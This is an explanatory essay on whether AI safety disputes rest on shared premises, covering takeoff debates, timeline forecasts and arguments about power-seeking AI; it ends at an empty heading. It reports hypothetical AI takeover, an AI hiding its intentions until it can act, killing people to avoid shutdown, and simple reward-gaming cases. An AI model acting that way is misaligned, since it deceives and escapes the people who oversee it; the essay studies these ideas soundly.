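# Whether visible dissent in AI safety spans only a narrow range of views

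## The claim that AI safety disputes share too many assumptions

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, together with related policy work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for technical ways of preventing large-scale harm from the deployment of AI, and places dangers such as mass surveillance in a wider subject. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its members work in the companies that build the most capable systems, in universities, in government institutes and in non-profits. A rough estimate for 2025 is about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy and other roles, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias in hiring software, is usually called AI ethics, and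 the two camps have a history of friction.

Much of the field's worry concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timeline is their estimate of when that, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Members of the field most fear misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A takeover by such a system was the most common scenario among the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), though some of them rejected its assumptions. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People in the field often summarize their views as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing such a catastrophe.

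People in AI safety argue publicly and at length. Some want governments to halt the training of more capable systems until someone can show that such systems are safe, while others would rather have careful developers build them first than leave the lead to careless ones. They have long argued about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which might take days or decades. In *All of KR's Comments + Replies*, KR, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reason for thinking a slow takeoff safer, which is that people can experiment with weaker systems before stronger ones can destroy them. KR also gives a reason to doubt this, since a society that already trusts the machine running its electrical grid may learn little from the extra time. People in the field also disagree about whether those who fear these systems should work for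 the companies that make them. Longterm Wiki's *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* lists closeness to the leading companies among the movement's possible mistakes, because the movement may lose its independence, and it also lists insularity and groupthink.

### The charge and the first replies

That last entry is a short version of an older complaint. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and early versions of the complaint came from the movement's own members. Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* won fifth place and $200 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's July 2020 forum prize. Cremer argued that a group whose members share values works efficiently in the short run but over time develops assumptions that nobody examines.

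In the same month, another contributor to the forum objected that people in AI safety in particular would not take outsiders seriously until they had absorbed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a fair amount of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays drew in many of the field's first members. A field whose members have all absorbed the same texts will tend to make the same mistakes. The essay's example came from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who pointed out that classic arguments for a sudden catastrophe had conflated the jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work, with the jump from AGI to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The arguments for a sudden second jump assumed a sudden first jump, and so made the catastrophe look more likely than they had shown it to be.

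Commenters replied that the field was less uniform than this. Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all prominent in it, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views and accepted only parts of them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, offered himself as a counterexample because he had started before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. KR thought such people were rare, but admitted that this was a subjective impression and asked whether Irving had met many others. Irving answered that producing them was part of his job. His case settles less than it first appears to, because he also said that most of the intuitions in the classic arguments needed only modest repair to fit his own way of thinking. This might be a sign that the intuitions are sound, since he reached them separately. But he had been talking to Christiano almost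 from the time he began to think about the subject in detail, so his thinking was not very independent.

The fullest version of the charge appeared on the same forum in October 2025, and it is more damaging than a complaint about reading lists. It criticises a worldview centred on AGI, in which AGI will probably come within some years, superintelligence may follow soon after, and an AI takeover is so vivid a prospect that members discuss mainly how it would happen. This worldview relies heavily on the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gather power and resources. Both may be sound in theory. But the second requires an agent that optimises hard for its goal, and the critic argues that people who hold this worldview assume future systems will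 be such agents instead of arguing for it.

The same assumptions also determine what counts as evidence. A chart of rising test scores alarms people who already believe that higher scores mean greater capabilities and that greater capabilities mean greater danger, but not people who doubt either link. The assumptions also lead people to explain disagreement by supposing that outsiders have not engaged with the arguments, reason badly, mean harm, or are frightened and hiding it.

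The charge draws its force from an account of how people change their minds. Members respond to evidence, moving between the view that AI will kill everyone suddenly and the view that people will lose control gradually. They come to think that today's language models will lead to AGI, or that some undiscovered design will. They turn from making AGI safe to preparing for the world after it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes a shift of this last kind, in which the movement would widen its work to include AI welfare, AI persuasion and the concentration of power. But according to the critic, few people leave the overarching picture. If that is right, members could quarrel openly, sincerely change their minds and debate civilly for decades without anyone testing the belief that makes the quarrels urgent. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* made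 a related point, that the near arrival of powerful AI is so central for many members that it may explain why their worldview struggles to spread beyond a limited pool of people.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The critic relied on impressions from several years among people in AI safety, and published under an arrangement, described in *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week* (2025), that lets anyone post a draft, however rough. A commenter who works on AI safety disputed the claim's scope, pointing to people at that February's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The commenter had found that many of them think catastrophe is merely likely enough to be worth preventing, and that they also worry about inequality, war, pandemics and climate. The critic accepted the correction and narrowed the claim to AI safety people within effective altruism.

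This concession exempts much of the wider field from the criticism, but it does not fully resolve the problem. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible and someone who thinks it is nearly certain may both assume that transformative AI is close.

Other evidence of variety can also miss assumptions that everyone shares. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) grew out of a conference on beneficial AGI held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Attendees had at least six distinct arguments for making AI safety a priority, and a person could believe any one of them without believing the others, although the sorting was subjective and the arguments overlapped. Variety in arguments matters more than variety in conclusions, because the case for prioritizing safety can survive if one argument fails. Still, everyone counted was at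 a conference about AGI, and all six arguments conclude that AI safety should be a priority. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, covers the most common and deepest disagreements among people in AI safety, so it cannot include a belief that all of them share.

One defence accepts the uniformity but denies that it was foolish. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht traces the uniformity to early strategy that was sound at the time and that later choices then had to follow. His concern is political, and he proposes that different advocates pursue different alliances. This would diversify the field's policies and public face, but not necessarily anyone's beliefs about AI.

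### Three tests of narrowness

Judging whether AI safety disputes are narrow, beyond impressions, requires saying what narrowness would look like. A shared premise is a claim that every side of a dispute accepts and without which the dispute would be pointless. Three tests can help find such premises.

The spread test measures how widely answers to a given question range. It is the easiest test to apply, because surveys supply the numbers, and the easiest to misuse, because the result depends on which question is asked. Suppose ten people give a p(doom) for the next ten years, and their answers range from 5% to 95%. They look deeply divided, but p(doom) is roughly the probability that transformative AI arrives in that period multiplied by the probability that it ends in catastrophe if it does. All ten might put the chance of arrival at 96% and disagree only about what would follow. An eleventh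 person who thinks arrival very unlikely would have a low p(doom), even if they agreed with the most worried of the ten about what would follow.

| | Transformative AI within ten years | Catastrophe if it arrives | p(doom) over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least worried of the ten | 96% | 5% | about 5% |
| Most worried of the ten | 96% | 99% | about 95% |
| Eleventh person | 10% | 99% | about 10% |

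Suppose ten people give widely different estimates of p(doom) but share one assumption, and an eleventh rejects that assumption but gives an estimate within the same range. The estimates alone would not show that the ten share an assumption or that the eleventh rejects it. A test for shared assumptions therefore has to ask about each issue separately, including timelines and conditional risks. Even if the answers fall in a narrow range, that does not prove a fault, since people who study a subject often agree because they have learned something about it.

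Another test, the absence test, is whether informed people outside the field hold positions that nobody inside it holds. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020), from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, went some way towards applying it. It drew on interviews with five people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave were insiders, while the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson were not. If Davis or Hanson had reasons for optimism that no insider would give, that would be the kind of gap the test is meant to find, but if their reasons matched the insiders', the field would be missing little by their absence.

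It is difficult to decide who counts as "informed". The July 2020 essay on the reading list considers the objection that biologists do not reserve places for followers of Lamarck. It answers that biology settled its closed questions through testable results, while AI safety is young and has far fewer of them. Outsiders may also reject the terms of a question, which leaves no answer to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, once pressed the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in a debate for his own story of the future. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan later replied that writing such scenarios makes sense only within Kokotajlo's worldview. A survey that asks when advanced AI will arrive would record a late date or none for them, and would miss what they think either way. Some people never get the chance to answer. Transformer's *The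 AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* touches on some academics' suspicion of the field.

The removal test consists of dropping a shared premise from a dispute and seeing how much disagreement remains. If all ten people in the example adopted the eleventh person's 10% probability that transformative AI arrives within the decade, and kept their other beliefs, their p(doom) for the decade would range from about 0.5% to about 10%. Most of the apparent gap between them therefore depended on a belief they shared. They would still disagree by a factor of twenty about the danger of transformative AI if it came, so the dispute would remain as a theoretical question but lose most of its urgency. The same is probably true of disputes about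 pausing, since whether to halt training this year is a pressing question if transformative AI may be a few years off and a strange one if it is a century away.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* shows how the test can separate premises that people usually accept together. One of its six claims is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Someone who accepts this claim rejects a belief behind much of the field's alarm, but still asks how a world with a superintelligence would go.

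A dispute can depend on a shared assumption without being flawed. Engineers who argue about how to brace a building against earthquakes all assume that earthquakes happen, and would have nothing to discuss otherwise. But people who think a danger is unreal will mostly work on something else, so it is a problem to cite a field's agreement as a reason to believe in the danger.

### What agreement is worth

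Suppose that an expert is twice as likely to accept a premise if it is true as if it is false. If ten such experts accept it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If all ten instead took the premise from one book, whose argument is twice as likely to persuade them if the premise is true, their agreement only doubles the odds, as one expert's would. And if only people who accept the premise ever join the field, its members would be unanimous whether or not the premise were true, so their unanimity is no evidence for it.

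Real groups fall somewhere between these cases, and a standard statistical formula shows roughly how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks. If n people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people whose errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. Nobody has measured ρ for beliefs about transformative AI, so these figures illustrate the effect and are not estimates for the field.

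FJehn's *In diversity lies epistemic strength* (2021) draws a practical lesson from historian of science Naomi Oreskes's *Why Trust Science?*: a community with more varied perspectives challenges more of its own assumptions, and so is more likely to come close to the truth. In terms of the formula, varied members lower ρ. This works only if the variety extends to the premise in question. If ten people with different politics, disciplines and nationalities all learned about AI timelines from the same few essays, their views on timelines will be nearly as correlated as those of ten friends.

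None of this is evidence that the premise is false. A belief that everyone picked up from one book may be correct, and the number of readers doesn't change how good the book's argument is. Judging whether transformative AI will arrive within a decade or so therefore requires examining the case for it.

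## Transformative AI soon as a premise of safety disputes

The argument that transformative AI will arrive soon matters to the charge of narrowness only if the field's disputes depend on that premise. The removal test can show whether they do. Suppose everyone in a dispute knows for certain that transformative AI is about fifty years away.

### The takeoff debate

The best-known argument about takeoff is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in a chat channel, and the two then debated directly. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the transcript that November (MIRI 2021).

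Christiano turned "gradual" into a testable claim. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he predicted that it would double within some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. His reasoning, which he and Yudkowsky discuss in the transcript, is that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already be very valuable, so companies would use it, the economy would visibly speed up, and people would see the danger coming.

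Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. He also expected regulators to keep early systems out of much of the economy, and thought that an AI able to hide most of its intentions would lie low until it could hide all of them. He therefore predicted that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

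Much of the argument was about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change could produce abilities that selection had neglected. Companies, he argued, will pursue useful abilities from the start and should find such gains early. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can extend ability across a vast range of tasks, and that nothing guarantees that developers will find weaker versions first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges that Christiano showed the chimpanzee example deserves little weight. It also notes that both men picked favourable comparisons, with Yudkowsky citing Bitcoin and the atomic bomb, and Christiano citing ships and chess programs.

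Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a great deal. Christiano wrote that their main disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligent AI exists, not afterwards. Yudkowsky more than once granted that some earlier AI might double the economy in four years, but answered that everyone would still die. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A survey before and after the debate asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1, for strongly agreeing with Christiano, to 9, for strongly agreeing with Yudkowsky, with no position for those who expected no takeoff at all. The median moved from 5 to 7.

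The range was once wider. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought that AI would change the world over decades or centuries, as farming and industry had. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which gave the field a fair reason to pay Hanson less attention. Christiano took over as the leading advocate of gradual change, and the gap between the two sides of the field's most famous debate shrank as a result.

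If superintelligence is fifty years away, both predictions still make sense, because each describes the years just before it arrives. The practical advice would change, though. Astral Codex Ten says that people who expect a slow takeoff should work on helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies, while people who expect a fast one should get the technical details of safety right in advance, since there will be no chance to learn by trial and error. With fifty years to go, the first group has little to do yet, because the companies and officials who will matter are mostly not in place. The second group might still want to start, because a problem that allows no trial and error could easily take fifty years to solve. The late date therefore reduces urgency more for Christiano's side than for Yudkowsky's. A believer in fast takeoff would also object to the fifty-year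 premise, because in that scenario nobody gets fifty years' notice, and conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives.

The two men had trouble finding any short-term prediction they disagreed on, because steady growth looks the same as steady growth followed by sudden death until the death happens. Some months later they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Astral Codex Ten was unsure how the result would bear on takeoff.

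### Pausing, and two kinds of alignment research

The dispute over pausing depends much more on transformative AI arriving soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They said a pause is urgent if AI that can replace human AI researchers is coming in 2027. They argued that companies are not on course to align such a system, and that a misaligned one assigned to improve itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position. The usual reply is that a careful company that pauses will hand the lead to careless ones.

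The arguments for pausing and for continuing are both weaker if transformative AI is far off. A one-year pause gives researchers 50% more time if the dangerous system is two years away, but only 2% more if it is fifty years away. The case for continuing depends on protecting a company's lead of a few months over its rivals, which would probably have vanished long before then. People could still argue about whether to pause because of the harm AI does now, but that is a different dispute.

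If transformative AI is decades away, MIRI's side has a stronger case in the dispute about how to do alignment research. MIRI has favoured building a mathematical theory of reliable agents, while Christiano and others have preferred methods for machine learning systems like those that already exist. *List of disagreements in AI safety* describes MIRI's approach as a slow sequence in which researchers notice a problem, express it in mathematics, solve it for a machine with unlimited computing power, and only then look for a practical solution. The list's compiler understood Christiano to think that this work is fine but that there isn't enough time for it. With fifty years available, that objection would disappear, and the empirical approach would look weaker, because experiments on today's language models might reveal little about the systems of the 2070s. Another objection would remain,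 because some critics never saw how MIRI's theory would help with AGI at all, and more time wouldn't help if intelligence has no simple core for a theory to describe.

These disputes require only a fair chance that transformative AI is near, not confidence that it is. One reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* accepted his thesis but argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, it would be riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Someone who takes this advice may argue about a pause this year while believing that transformative AI will probably come later. The field therefore needs a weaker premise, and one easier to defend, than critics often attribute to it.

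### How strongly people believed it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who criticised the classic arguments for a sudden AI catastrophe, once suspected that people in the field had believed the stronger version of those arguments without good reason. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would urge people doing other good work to switch to AI. In a later Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, someone asked whether the community had deferred too much or examined too little when it prioritised AI risk. Garfinkel answered that he felt something had gone wrong but wasn't sure what.

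As he remembered it, people around 2017 felt strongly that AI posed a grave danger, that timelines were probably short, and that AGI would arrive suddenly. People seriously asked whether anyone should start a machine learning PhD, since it might be too late by the time they finished. They also thought all the criticisms of the classic arguments were weak. By 2020, he thought, belief in very short timelines and sudden progress had declined, and people's worries about AI had become more varied.

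Garfinkel doubted that new evidence had caused the change. Many of the arguments for continuous progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some did. There was little new evidence for long timelines beyond the continued absence of AGI. He suspected that people had deferred too much to one another and underestimated how uncertain prominent members were, and that newcomers with milder views had shifted the average.

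Garfinkel also warned that his memory might be exaggerated. One person replied that fundamental disagreements had been clear since 2016, that most people with considered views had barely changed them, and that most of the shift came from new arrivals. This person had never heard anyone seriously suggest that a doctorate would take too long. Another had, and wondered whether the idea was more common around San Francisco than in Europe. These are only a few people's recollections, and they conflict. Garfinkel recalled a community more confident than its arguments justified, while the first respondent thought the average view had shifted mainly because new people joined, but neither described the community changing its mind because of new evidence.

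Detailed forecasts followed soon afterwards. In *AMA*, Cotra dates her draft report on AI timelines to September 2020, when she was a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Critics could now dispute particular numbers and methods rather than a general sense that transformative AI was near.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

The forecasts that have received the most attention come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and the resulting systems quickly become superintelligent. In one of its endings, those systems destroy humanity. The median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were all later than 2027, and have since moved in both directions.

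| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Third forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 (Larsen) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 (Halstead) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 (Halstead) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the milestones differ. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, strong AGI means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. AI reaches the less demanding Automated Coder milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than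 employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The forecasters lengthened their estimates in 2025 in response to events and improvements to their model. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that they put superintelligence at about 2034. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many people had extended their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

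In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that by August events were moving at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that AI was progressing about twice as fast at Anthropic as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

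Every median in the table is within ten years of when the forecaster stated it. These forecasters are not protecting a fixed belief, since they have published revisions in both directions, but long timelines appear mostly in the tails of their estimates. In August, Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead's equivalent date was January 2050.

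Others in and around the field doubted forecasts of 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He warned that a plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is no better than one that assumes they won't come that soon. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with the position he had endorsed. Neither holds the fifty-year view, and they disagree with Kokotajlo mostly about how soon a danger that all three take seriously might arrive.

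### The arguments for a near date

The oldest of the main forecasting methods estimates how much computation AGI would need, using the human brain as a guide, and predicts AGI for the time when developers will have that much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, and Cotra's report follows it. The method provides one of the field's main arguments for alarm, but Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed people in the field, has raised an important objection to it. He thinks that transformative AI will arrive when someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, not because someone enlarges an existing design. As he says, the Hiroshima bomb was not a bigger version of some previous bomb. If he is right, the growth of computing power is little help in predicting the date, which could be earlier or later than the forecast.

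A newer forecasting method uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR's measurements have risen quickly, and a forecaster can extend the trend to the length at which AI could replace engineers. In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the growth is faster than exponential, and the answer greatly changes the forecast date.

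The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which had not released comparable data, and Naam's critique uses little if any evidence from there, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

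Revenue offers a check that does not rely on tests. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this some weight but points out that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI. A larger problem is that $100 trillion is close to the output of the whole world economy, so extending the trend that far already assumes that AI will transform the economy.

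Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, an Automated Coder would arrive in D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months, where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates imply about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), which puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away, in May 2028.

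If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the forecast moves only to about spring 2030. To push it back fifty years with his other figures, the doubling time would have to be nearly twelve years. So arguing that AI helps programmers less than they think does little to support a much later date. A stronger objection is that the doubling will stop, because some parts of the work resist automation or the easy gains run out. The evidence for rapid doubling is also uncertain, since it comes largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably overestimate their uplift, but notes that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias were itself growing.

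The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that task length, revenue and uplift gave similar dates. But their model uses each of these to set the same quantity, the amount of effective computing power that an Automated Coder needs. The three forecasts share the rest of the model, so any error there would affect all three dates, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be.

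Even if all these methods correctly predict automated AI research, superintelligence requires another step. Tadepalli says a key assumption of the AI Futures Project's model, and in turn of the AI safety community, is that going from superhuman AI researchers to AI that surpasses experts at everything is just another milestone of AI research. People with long timelines usually deny this, arguing that progress will depend on things AI researchers cannot speed up by thinking, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but is undecided. He points out that METR studied only how much AI is speeding up AI research, so people who rejected the further step before the study have no reason to accept it now.

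The early date itself is well examined, since its defenders have published their methods, admitted weaknesses and changed their numbers. The charge that they are making an unexamined assumption is more plausible for this last step, which is also much harder to test before it happens.

### Outsiders after 2026

The belief that transformative AI would arrive soon once distinguished the safety field from most other people interested in AI, but by late 2026 many company leaders held similar views. The joint essay in Asterisk had already noted that major companies claimed they would automate AI research and achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, while acknowledging that the company might fail completely. When METR published its study on 5 November, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish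 agreed with many of its conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Belief in an early and rapid transformation had also spread. That September, the blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), described belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs as well as safety people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that some previously skeptical watchers of the industry had partly changed their minds. It also quoted Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article called that timeline an outlier even within the safety community,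 where the consensus is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of converts suggests. AI companies benefit when investors believe that their products will soon be enormously powerful. Many of the people involved also know one another well, and Mother Jones mentions that Christiano is married to Cotra, who now works at METR. But people inside the companies can see evidence that outsiders cannot. METR's researchers also seem not to have gone looking for confirmation of a shared assumption. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

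However, outsiders can't properly check the finding. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company then redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. One skeptic of the intelligence explosion complained that too much was missing. Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needed much more and better concrete evidence.

Academics have not converged in the same way. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. They reject the early date but have said what would show them to be wrong, agreeing in writing with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that the world will not be normal at all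 if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade.

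## Misaligned AI as the central danger

Transformative AI could arrive soon and still turn out well. Most people in the field who expect a catastrophe base that view on an argument about misalignment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into four steps: some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of these will develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of the misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, and this will permanently disempower humanity.

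The argument that an AI with goals would seek power relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal. Staying switched on also helps, because a system that is off can't pursue any goal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) retells Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI has reason to kill people who might turn it off and to turn their bodies into paperclips, though it bears them no malice.

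### Which steps people dispute

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a longer version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He tried not to rely on the idea that AI systems maximise a single goal, and he put less weight than some others on a sudden leap in capabilities. His argument has six premises about the world by 2070, and people in the field dispute some far more than others.

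| Premise | Dispute within the field |
| --- | --- |
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | Rare, except about the date |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | Rare |
| Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | Constant |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways | Common |
| This will grow until humanity is fully disempowered | Common |
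| That will be an existential catastrophe | Rare |

These ratings are based on the field's published disputes, and a survey about each premise might give different ones. The debates between MIRI and Christiano mostly concern the middle rows. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* challenges the fifth premise by claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and some experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* doubted the takeover scenario. Objections to the first and last premises come more often from elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites writers who doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070. He also notes that some philosophers think adding happy people doesn't make the world better, which would make a future without humans less of a disaster.

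The field did invite criticism of the argument. Open Philanthropy asked at least a dozen people to review Carlsmith's draft, and published the comments of those who consented. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of his premises to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he raised that estimate a year later. Nate Soares of MIRI and Eli Lifland thought that dividing up the risk this way made it look too small. Listing things that must all go wrong makes catastrophe seem unlikely, although safety may need many things to go right.

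Two other reviewers, the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, have since examined the claim about power more closely. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the argument for catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

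Advocates of the argument reply that training often gives AI the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but points out that they involve very simple systems and small stakes. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Using an example from Stuart Russell, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

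This last test is weak evidence. The model's answer shows that it can identify the right thing to say, and Thorstad himself acknowledges the worry that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. But his main objection doesn't depend on the test. Anyone who expects flawed goals to become goals that outweigh human survival needs a further argument. Some researchers have tried to supply one by proving mathematically that keeping options open serves most possible goals. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim either.

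Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. If so, the argument is strongest for extremely capable systems, and AI safety researchers seldom debate whether people will build them.

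### Catastrophe without a rebellion

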